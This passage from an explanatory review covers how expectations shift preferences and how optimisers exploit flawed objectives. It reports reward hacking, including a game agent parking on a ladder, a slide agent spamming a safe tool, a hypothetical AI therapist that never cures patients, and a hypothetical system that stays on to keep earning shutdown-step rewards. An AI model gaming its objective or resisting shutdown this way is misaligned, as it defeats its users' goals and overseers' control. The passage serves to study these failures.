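Suppose the decision maker scores plans on earnings and on quiet for the neighbours, and prefers the plan closest to an ideal that combines the best available score on each. Plan X scores 6 and 3, and plan Y scores 3 and 5, so the ideal is 6 and 5. X is 2 away from it and Y is 3 away, so she prefers X. Then someone finds plan Z, which scores 0 for earnings and 9 for quiet. The ideal moves to 6 and 9. By straight-line distance, X and Z are now both 6 away and Y is only 5 away, so she switches to Y, although neither X nor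 Y has changed.

The switch depends on how she measures distance from the ideal. If she added up the shortfalls, she would prefer X both before the discovery, when the totals are 2 for X and 3 for Y, and after it, when they are 6 and 7. Under this rule, moving the ideal adds the same amount to every plan's total, so it cannot change their order. The move matters only to someone who minds one large shortfall more than several small ones with the same total.

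Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, explains why Zeleny keeps the goal out of reach. If people aim at a goal they can already attain, the option closest to it may be worse on every objective than another option. Setting the goal far enough beyond the attainable set prevents this. Wierzbicki objects that setting goals appeals to people because they can choose realistic ones. His own methods instead have a computer improve on any goal that turns out to be attainable.

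He also cites Herbert Simon's view that, in practice, people learn what level of each result to aim for and stop searching when they reach it. When a level proves easy to attain, they may raise it, but usually for later decisions rather than the present one. If Simon is right, news about project B may change how the decision maker judges next year's projects more than how she judges this year's. People can also lower their levels when their options are poor, which raises the moral problem of adaptive preferences.

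*Multiple Criteria Decision Making (MCDM)* (Zeleny, 2011) argues that trade-offs are properties of the set of feasible options and that goals in themselves never conflict. Among plans X, Y and Z, earnings conflict with quiet, but a plan that scored 6 on earnings and 9 on quiet would end the conflict. Even so, someone may know in advance that she would give up two units of earnings for one of quiet, whatever the options are. Zeleny's point applies most strongly to people who have no such fixed rate and work one out from the options in front of them.

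### Experiments with tedious work

To show that expectations change tastes, an experimenter has to change what people expect without telling them anything new about the options' value. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues paid students in Bonn 20 cents a table to count the zeros in tables of 150 digits. The students worked alone and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card promising the student's earnings from counting, and the other promised a fixed sum, 3 euros for 60 students and 7 euros for another 60. The students opened their envelopes only after they stopped working.

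A standard model of effort predicts no difference between the groups, because counting more tables doesn't change the fixed sum. If expectations serve as reference points, a student who has earned 4 euros but could receive 7 instead can reduce a possible loss by continuing to work. The 7-euro group did work longer (p = 0.044) and earn more (p = 0.046). Students were especially likely to stop when their earnings equaled their group's fixed sum, and those who showed more loss aversion in separate lottery choices stopped closer to it.

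Heffetz doubts that this evidence isolates a change in taste. The students didn't know that the fixed sum had been set at random, so some may have taken 7 euros as a hint about how much work was normal, which would change their beliefs rather than their tastes. Heffetz also cites a replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues with 318 people, in which the effect shrank to 36 per cent of its original size (p = 0.16).

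Later experimenters removed the hint by giving everyone some chance of $0 and some chance of $14 as the fixed sum, and varying only the probabilities. Effort fell sharply when the chance of $14 rose from 1/8 to 2/8, but at 3/8 it was slightly higher than at 1/8. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this pattern. It is also evidence against the standard model, in which the probabilities should make no difference.

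### Experiments with mugs and pens

Other tests use the endowment effect, people's tendency to hold on to an object because they have been given it. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, they hold on because they expect to keep the object and would feel giving it up as a loss. People who expect to be able to trade it should therefore be more willing to part with it.

In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave 45 people a mug and tossed a coin in front of them to decide whether they would have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Among those with a 10 per cent chance, 77 per cent chose to keep the mug, compared with 43 per cent of the others. In an earlier version, 63 people were told their chance but not that it was random, and the result reversed: 38 per cent of those with the low chance kept the mug, compared with 71 per cent of those with the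 high chance. These participants may have guessed that nobody would restrict the swap unless the pen was worth more. A small change in what people could infer outweighed any effect of expectations on taste.

Ericson and Fuster also asked 112 people how much money they would accept in place of an object, and the answers again supported the theory. According to Heffetz, a replication with 262 people found an effect 69 per cent as large as the original (p = 0.055).

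Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tried to isolate expectations by removing ownership. Each of 102 people tossed a coin that assigned them a mug or a pen. One group had a 99 per cent chance of receiving the assigned item and a 1 per cent chance of receiving whichever item they chose. For the other group, the chances were reversed. People favoured the assigned item, but no more so when they were almost certain to get it. A second experiment with 434 people found only small differences, often in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Heffetz and List reported further tests in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*. Heffetz writes that the sample eventually reached 560 and that the results rule out a difference as large as the 34 points Ericson and Fuster found.

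A participant can understand a probability well enough to pass a quiz on it without having got used to it. Heffetz suspected that this explained the conflict, since Ericson and Fuster had explained the chances aloud and with graphics, while Heffetz and List had used printed text. In two new experiments, 480 people chose between a water bottle and a chocolate bar. Some rolled a die 18 times and coloured in a box after each roll to show how often their choice would count. Others did the same exercise with odds unrelated to their choice.

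Heffetz then pooled the results with earlier data, for a total of 822 people. Without the relevant exercise, being assigned an item made people 21 percentage points more likely to choose it when they expected a free choice, and 7 points more likely when they didn't. With the exercise, the figures were 2 and 20 points, a change in the direction Kőszegi and Rabin predict (p = 0.02). Heffetz presents the exercise as exploratory, with a design based largely on intuition. Similar exercises made no significant difference in two experiments on counting, with 127 and 120 people.

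### People who like gains more than they dislike losses

Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss averse. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption could explain much of the conflict among their results. Some people are gain-seeking, with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) below 1, and a change in expectations should push them in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. The average response across both groups can then be close to zero even if nearly everyone responds.

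In the first experiment, 500 participants in San Diego said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Loss-averse people should offer less work when the rate is uncertain, and gain-seekers more. Of the 453 people with usable answers, 71 per cent were classed as loss averse and 29 per cent as gain-seeking. Everyone then made two more choices. Both gave an even chance of earning 20 cents a line; otherwise, participants would usually get $0 in one choice and $20 in the other.

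People offered about 26 per cent more work when the alternative was usually $20. More loss-averse people responded more strongly, though the correlation was only 0.18. The design also weakens the objection about hints, because the same sums appeared in both choices. But gain-seekers also offered slightly more work, whereas the theory predicts they would offer less.

The second experiment repeated the test with objects and 1,024 people in Bonn. Campos-Mercade and colleagues first estimated each person's loss aversion from how much she favoured an object they had given her at random. They then gave her a different object and asked whether she wanted to exchange it. Some people had a free choice, while others faced an even chance that the experimenters would make the exchange whatever they chose. People in the second group might lose the object even if they tried to keep it, but choosing to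 exchange removed the uncertainty, so loss-averse people should have been more willing to exchange.

On average, the risk of a forced exchange made no difference. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014), an earlier study with a similar design, had also rejected the prediction. But the effect depended on λ. Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimate that the risk makes someone with a λ of 0.5 about 23 percentage points less willing to exchange, and someone with a λ of 2.5 about 21 points more willing. The effect changes sign at a λ of about 1.5, whereas the theory predicts 1.

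Even with loss aversion included, the regression by Campos-Mercade and colleagues accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in who exchanged. They suggest that attention and attachment to the status quo may also play a part. Their predictions rest on a 2007 extension of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which the reference point adapts immediately to the person's own choice. Oddly, this version implies that a person with η = 1 and a λ above 3 would turn down a free ticket with an even chance of a prize, because the possible disappointment outweighs the prize. Partly for this reason, they cap their estimates of λ at 3.

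Campos-Mercade and colleagues also estimated loss aversion from money lotteries in the San Diego experiment. Those estimates barely correlated with the ones from transcription (0.09) and did not predict how people responded to the change in expectations. An analyst therefore can't measure a decision maker's loss aversion once, with a few lotteries, and use that estimate to remove the influence of expectations from her other answers.

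The experiments also don't show how strong these effects are outside the laboratory. Participants formed their expectations within minutes, about small sums and cheap objects. Someone who has planned around a forecast for a year may be far more attached to it, or may have had time to adjust. None of the experimenters asked people to rank the same finished outcomes before and after seeing the best policy, which would be the most direct test of whether learning what is attainable changes tastes.

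## What happens when an objective chosen on wrong information is optimised?

A decision maker who has misjudged project B can change her mind when she learns she was wrong, but an optimiser already given her earlier ranking will keep maximising it. If the ranking only contains a bad forecast, the damage may be small. For example, she gets 6 from funding A when she could have had 7 from B. The damage can be far worse if the objective counts the value of what a situation leads to as part of the situation's own value, because an optimiser may be able to collect that false value repeatedly.

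### Rewarding the means

In chess, designers can easily keep means and ends apart. As Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains, they can give won positions a reward of 1, lost positions −1 and all others 0. In messier tasks, some of the value of the means tends to end up in the reward. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy objective and V\* for the value of each state under the optimal policy, measured relative to what that policy earns on average. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are a positive number c and a constant k such that

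c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

The degree of conflation is β (0 < β ≤ 1). At β = 1 the proxy is the value function. The formula includes c and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how much a small β can matter. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal and a large amount M in the terminal goal. In the common state and the instrumental goal, the agent can choose to move or stay at each step. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal. From there it always returns to the common state on the next step.

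Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal, so it gets a total reward of 19 every 102 steps. Suppose the proxy is right except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The formula then gives a β of about 0.10.

| Policy | True average per step | Proxy average per step |
|---|---|---|
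| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves, which is the worst thing it could do. The proxy gives a reward of 20 for the terminal goal and only 1 for the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect the 20 only once every 102 steps, while it can collect the 1 at every step.

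The outcome is very sensitive to ε. With M at 20, the worst policy wins once β exceeds about 0.06 if ε is 1/100, about 0.17 if ε is 1/10, and about 0.63 if ε is 1/2. The same error in the objective can therefore be harmless in one environment but make the worst policy win in another.

### What the theorems add

Theorem 1 generalises the table. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 on average once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², so M must exceed 900 when β is 0.1. These bounds are conservative, since an M of 20 was enough above.

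The geometry explains the fragility. Marklund and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The attainable shares form a triangle, which is very flat because no policy can spend even 1 per cent of its time at the terminal goal when ε is 1/100. An optimiser picks the corner furthest in the direction of the rewards. Because the triangle is so flat, tilting that direction slightly is enough to move the optimum from the best corner to the worst.

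Theorem 2 shows how a common learning method can completely conflate reward with value. An evaluator compares pairs of single steps that start in the same state. She judges them by reward plus value, but the analyst assumes that she counts only rewards. Because both steps share a starting state, only the values of the next states separate them, and the analyst's model can attribute that difference only to reward. Given enough data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

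In Theorem 3, an agent with this learned reward in the three-state environment ends up with an average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. When M is 20, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8, with the common state set to 0, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by leaving the instrumental goal.

The evaluator in Theorem 3 knows the optimal policy perfectly and her judgements contain no false beliefs, so the disaster comes entirely from treating values as rewards. Giving people better information about the best policy can correct a mistaken forecast, but it doesn't make it safe for an optimiser to treat their rankings as rewards.

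### Where this happens

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment dangerous: it has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but that give well below the average reward.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the player can collect the reward for completing it only once. When Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward in 2018, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another game, Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed the suspect, which Marklund and colleagues interpret as a sign of a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

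Designers make similar errors when they write rewards by hand. In 1998, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for getting closer to a goal learned to circle it. In 2016, a boat in a racing game drove in circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing the lap. Language models now write reward functions too, and can make the same mistake. In one task in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model gave an agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. This kind of failure is easy to spot where someone can measure success separately from reward. The paper's software looks for high reward with low success and warns the model before it tries again.

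*Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides. Late in training, the agent did little except call a tool for reviewing the deck, because every successful tool call earned 0.01 and this tool never failed, while more productive tools could fail and lose it points. The researchers had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which contributed to the problem. An earlier version of the agent from the same training run worked.

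Marklund and colleagues also offer two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and later for longer. If its objective rewards each short abstention, and cured patients leave, it scores highest by never curing anyone. The provider would surely notice and fix this, but might then face the same problem with some other intermediate step. In the second, people want a system to shut down, but its objective rewards steps towards shutting down, so it stays on to keep taking them.

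These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how common it is. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

### Right at the optimum and wrong below it

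An objective can also identify the optimal policy correctly and still misrank the other policies. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Walking on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb. From the high path, the best policy is to jump down twice straight away, which is worth 70 rather than 100 because the agent has to pass through the middle path.

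Standard objectives in reinforcement learning use a fixed discount: they multiply the weight on rewards by the same factor γ, say 0.9, for each step into the future. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives the optimal policy its true utility in every state, and also gives the right utility to any single action followed by the optimal policy:

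R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × E[U\*(s′)]

U\* is the true utility when the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and s′ is the next state. On the cliff, spending one more step on the high path before jumping is worth 60, so the reward for that step is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. The reward for the equivalent step on the middle path is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. An agent that stays on one path forever collects that reward at every step, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is ten times the reward for a single step.

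| Policy, starting on the high path | True utility | Score on the fixed-discount objective |
|---|---|---|
| Jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Jump down once and stay on the middle path | −2 | −20 |

The −2 comes from the version of the true utilities that Pitis works out in full. The two inferior policies have swapped ranks. A different γ wouldn't help, because staying on the middle path forever always scores 10 more than staying on the high one. The objective fails because each step's reward assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next step on, and an agent that stays put never does.

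None of this matters to an agent that finds the optimum. But if an agent has discovered the first jump and not the second, moving from the high path to the middle one raises its score by 10 and lowers its true utility by 52. Pitis proves that the gap between score and utility is a linear function of how far the agent falls short of the optimal score, so the gap is zero at the optimum. This doesn't guarantee that a higher score along the way means higher true utility. Pitis thinks people's preferences may be so complex that every agent, human or artificial, will always fall short of the optimum.

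It therefore makes sense to test an objective on mediocre options as well as the best one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of courses of events with the ranking implied by a reward function, and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the cliff table, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, even though the objective picks the right policy.

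### Disappointment without a wrong goal

Optimisation also disappoints people whose goals are right. Suppose two projects are both worth 6, and an analyst's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 5 or 7. Neither estimate is biased, but there is a three in four chance that at least one of them is 7. If the analyst always picks the project with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 6.5, while the project delivers 6. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

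Their proof compares the option with the highest estimate to the truly best option. The first option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

The average disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value with normally distributed errors. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. It shrinks when one option is clearly better. If three true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from 0.22. It also shrinks when the estimates tend to err in the same direction. If the analyst's two estimates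 are always both high or both low, choosing between them doesn't favour overestimates, and the average disappointment is zero.

The optimiser's curse is a different problem from a wrong goal. In the example of the two projects, choosing the one with the higher estimate does no harm, since both are worth 6, and more careful estimates would reduce the disappointment. In the three-state environment, the agent expects a proxy score of 1 per step and gets exactly that, so someone who checks only the scores will never be disappointed. Comparing predicted with achieved scores can reveal the optimiser's curse, but to discover a wrong goal someone has to judge the results by another standard.

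Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what such options are usually worth. Suppose projects are usually worth about 6, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 8 whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 should move halfway back, to 7. An estimate of 9 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 should move four-fifths of the way, to 6.6. The ranking of the two projects reverses although nobody's goals have changed.

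Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation are supposed to come from. Hierarchical analysis provides part of the answer by using the whole group of estimates to work out what such options are usually worth. Smith and Winkler used this approach, and in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls co-writing a paper that also used it and came out a year after theirs. Ben-Haim instead proposes naming an outcome that would be good enough and choosing the option that can absorb the largest error and still deliver it. If the decision maker needs 6, the option estimated at 8 can absorb an error of two standard deviations, and the option estimated at 9 only one and a half. If she needs 7.5, they can absorb 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations respectively, so the option estimated at 9 becomes the safer choice. Under this rule, someone who raises her requirements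 after learning what is attainable may have good reason to switch.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually choose objectives by watching how a learner behaves when trained on them. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then tested whether a reward function that works with one learner works with others.

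Booth and colleagues tested reward functions in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's real task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 of these functions with one learning algorithm and ranked them by how well the agent did at the real task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again, the two rankings barely correlated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

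Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 functions that people wrote. One function scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Booth and colleagues chose this example because its gap was extreme, so the optimiser's curse applies to it. In 30 fresh runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller but still large gap.

They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same environment. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test of overfitting, because a reward fails if it does worse with any one of the three. More worryingly, 53 per cent of all the participants submitted a reward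 whose optimal policy was wrong in some layouts.

The cause was often conflation, as most participants (83 per cent) set the four numbers by asking how good each condition was. One of them gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. With those numbers, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Another participant's reward worked when food and water were close together, but when they were in opposite corners the best policy was to stay at the water. The agent in the three-state environment similarly stays at the instrumental goal when the terminal goal is hard to reach again. Booth and colleagues see such results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself. However, they tested only one small environment, and it had an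 agreed measure of success, which many real tasks lack.

Three years later, software can do the trial and error. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives a language model earlier reward functions and their training results, and prompts it for a new one with a higher task score. Since the results come from a particular learner, the rewards could overfit to that learner in the same way. People can also get help choosing rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to select rewards for the environment with food and water, and found that seeing the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient increased by 41 per cent the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good policies.

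### Rewards that fail the next learner

Similarly, a learned reward can be wrong even when the agent trained with it behaves well. An algorithm usually learns the reward while it trains the agent, using people's comparisons of clips of the agent's behaviour as it improves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by freezing them and using them to train new agents from scratch.

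In an experiment with a simulated running animal, McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first agent ran better but the new agents ran worse. Human inconsistency can't explain the failure, because the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips of a well-trained agent showed almost only good running, so the learned reward gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. They saw no significant effect of this kind in their simpler environments.

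In another experiment, the agent earned rewards for staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so there was little data on it, and the learned reward sometimes contained large false rewards there. Some new agents trained on the learned reward found these and earned almost no true reward, while others did better than the first agent. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately learned rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the first. This looks like the optimiser's curse within an objective. A new agent searches for the highest learned reward, which is often an overestimate, and averaging shrinks the largest errors.

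Later results are more encouraging but don't remove the worry. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed rewards. The researchers trained new agents on the corrected rewards from different random starting points, and for longer than before. Most of the rewards held up, but performance in a blood glucose monitoring task deteriorated with much longer training. The researchers advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, so the reward is reliable only for a learner of about the same strength. *FIERCE* (2026), on robots that learn from predictions of progress and failure, treats it as a separate empirical question whether a failure score stays accurate after the policy changes.

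### When shaping helps

Putting human beliefs into an objective can help because learning from success alone can be hopelessly slow. An agent that wanders at random may never reach the goal, and so may never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Evolution may have done something similar, since desires for food and play seem to be hardwired although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly. In an earlier version of the environment with food and water, the best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 also favoured drinking. It subtracted 0.05 per step when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 when it was only hungry. This gave the agent a reason to drink but not to stay at the water, where it would still lose 0.01 per step from hunger.

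In the three-state environment, with M at 20 and ε at 1/100, such a bonus can raise the reward for the instrumental goal from −1 to anything below about 0.198 without changing the optimal policy. Above that, staying put yields more reward than going round. But to calculate this limit, the designer has to know how often the agent can reach the terminal goal, which usually nobody knows yet.

A safer method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, doesn't require this knowledge. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a guess at the state's value, and changes the reward to

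r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus when it enters a promising state and loses the bonus when it leaves. For long-run averages in the three-state environment, we can set γ to 1. Staying at the instrumental goal then adds Φ − Φ = 0 at each step, so it still averages −1, and going round still averages 0.19, however wrong the guess about which states are promising. A bad guess may slow learning, but it can't change the goal.

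Muslimani and colleagues extend this result to inferior options. When events continue indefinitely, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all courses of events if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, the potential of the starting state doesn't cancel out, and the ranking may change.

The optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, is another reward with the right optimal policy. But Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues trained agents on learned approximations of it in 2024, and the agents did poorly in a set of tasks.

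Designers may also shape rewards when they don't need to. In the study by Booth and colleagues, every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry, yet 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

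## Can goals be separated from beliefs in judgements of unfinished outcomes?

When an evaluator picks between two unfinished outcomes, her choice reflects both what she wants and what she expects to happen next. An optimiser that treats both as reward can get stuck pursuing a means to her ends. To separate her goals from her beliefs, an analyst needs a model of choice, meaning an assumption about how she scores each outcome before she picks one. Reward-learning researchers use three main models, which differ in how they treat her beliefs about what happens next.

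### Three ways to score a clip

A clip starts in state s₀, shows some actions and stops in state s_T. Each sum below runs over the actions in the clip.

| Score | Formula | What the analyst assumes about the evaluator's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | They don't affect her choice |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)] | They affect her choice and are correct |
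| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | They affect her choice and may be wrong |

Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, while V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s onwards. The advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. In the bootstrapped return, V is the return the evaluator expects after the last state.

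Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret because partial return can give odd results. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

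If the result of every action is certain, cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return with optimal values, minus the value of the starting state. The two projects show why the starting state matters. A has earned 4 so far and will earn 2 more under the optimal policy, while B has earned 1 and will earn 6 more. Suppose the most A could have earned from the start was 6, and the most B could have earned was 9.

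| Score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 4 | 1 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, with her first forecast | 6 | 3 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, with the optimal policy | 6 | 7 | B |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −2 | A |

B will earn more than A from here, but B's managers have already wasted 2, and A's managers have wasted nothing. Someone deciding which project to keep should look at the bootstrapped return, and someone deciding which manager to promote should look at regret.

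Luck also doesn't affect regret. The trader took ice cream on a day with a 20 per cent chance of sun, and she earned 10 because the sun came out. Her cumulative advantage was still −4, because ice cream was worth 2 on average and books 6. Under the two readings that Pitis distinguished, an evaluator judges the result when using the bootstrapped return and the decision when using cumulative advantage.

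### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the role of beliefs with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. In clip A, it takes one step to the left, away from the treasure. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. A has the higher partial return because each step carries a small penalty and A has fewer steps. But an evaluator who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

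Suppose the grid is a row of eight cells with the treasure in cell 8. The robot starts in cell 2 and gets a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the treasure. Clip A ends in cell 1 and clip B in cell 4.

| What the evaluator believes | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 is a dead end | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

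Both evaluators want the same thing, and one false belief reverses the choice.

Now suppose the row doesn't wrap around, the learning algorithm has the correct map, and the evaluator picks A. If the analyst assumes that the evaluator chooses by cumulative advantage with correct beliefs, the algorithm can fit her choice only by putting a large reward near the left end. If the analyst assumes that she chooses by bootstrapped return, the algorithm can fit it by inferring that she assigns a high value to cell 1, without changing the reward.

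Her other answers show which explanation is right. In the bootstrapped return, a belief counts once, at the last state, while a reward counts every time the robot collects it. For example, one clip might go straight from cell 2 to cell 4, while another visits cell 1 on the way. Both end in cell 4, so the forecasts cancel out. The direct route then scores −2 and the detour −4, so the direct route wins whatever she believes about the left edge. If she wanted the robot to visit cell 1, and a visit was worth 5 to her, the detour would score 1 and win.

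### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy generalise this argument in their Alignment Theorem, which concerns two sets of preferences. The evaluator's goals are preferences over lotteries whose prizes are endless sequences of states and actions. The preferences an analyst can ask about are over clips.

The first axiom requires that some reward function express her goals. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected discounted total reward in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Roughly, she prefers a higher average reward per step and breaks ties in favor of the lottery that yields more reward along the way.

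The second axiom links clips to goals. It requires that she imagine how each clip would continue, using some policy and some account of how the environment works. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the first clip with its imagined continuation to the second with its own. The policy and the account can both be wrong, but under them the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the clip stopped.

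If both axioms hold, some pair (r, V) reproduces all her choices between clips, and r expresses her goals in every such pair. The analyst can therefore fit both functions to her choices, discard V and give r to the optimiser.

The proof subtracts from each reward the long-run average that the evaluator expects. Suppose two evaluators both give a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. The first expects a robot to spend 90 per cent of its time at the goal, and the second expects 50 per cent. The first evaluator's relative rewards are then 0.1 at the goal and −0.9 elsewhere, and the second's are 0.5 and −0.5. Being at the goal is better by 1 in both cases, so the two functions rank all endless streams identically. The evaluators' different beliefs affect only V and a constant.

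The theorem relies on the condition about long-run shares. If an evaluator believes that one wrong turn will trap the robot for good, the average she expects depends on where the clip stops. The correction is then no longer constant, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The second axiom also assumes that she imagines the same continuation throughout. If she learns the optimal policy halfway through a session, her earlier and later answers reflect different forecasts, and no single V will fit both. An analyst who knows when she learned it could fit one V to the earlier answers and another to the later ones, while keeping the reward the same up to a constant. But she can also learn from the clips themselves. If she watches the robot bump into the left wall, she may stop believing that the grid wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy leave this kind of learning to future work. They also assume that she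 sees everything relevant in the clip, since otherwise an agent might learn to make the visible part look good.

An evaluator who ignores the future seems to break the second axiom, because she acts as if V were 0 everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy handle this case by adding a fictitious state, worth 0, that she imagines entering when the clip ends. The bootstrapped model therefore includes partial return as a special case, so in principle an analyst loses nothing by using it if people turn out not to look ahead.

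### A test with simulated evaluators

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in the top right corner. They simulated two evaluators who gave a reward of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around and so put a high value on all the corners. Each compared pairs of short random clips, with some noise in the answers.

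The method recovered the same reward function from both evaluators. With clips that ended in different cells, it took about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, because at 50 questions per person it would require 300 people who share the same goals and beliefs.

Learning slowed down when the researchers multiplied the first evaluator's values by 2, 4 or 8, because her forecasts then outweighed the rewards. It sped up when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell, especially when the values were large. This is probably the most practical lesson of the test, because an analyst can choose such pairs without knowing anything about the evaluator's beliefs. However, the simulated evaluators followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the test shows that the method works if people choose this way, but not whether they do.

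### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

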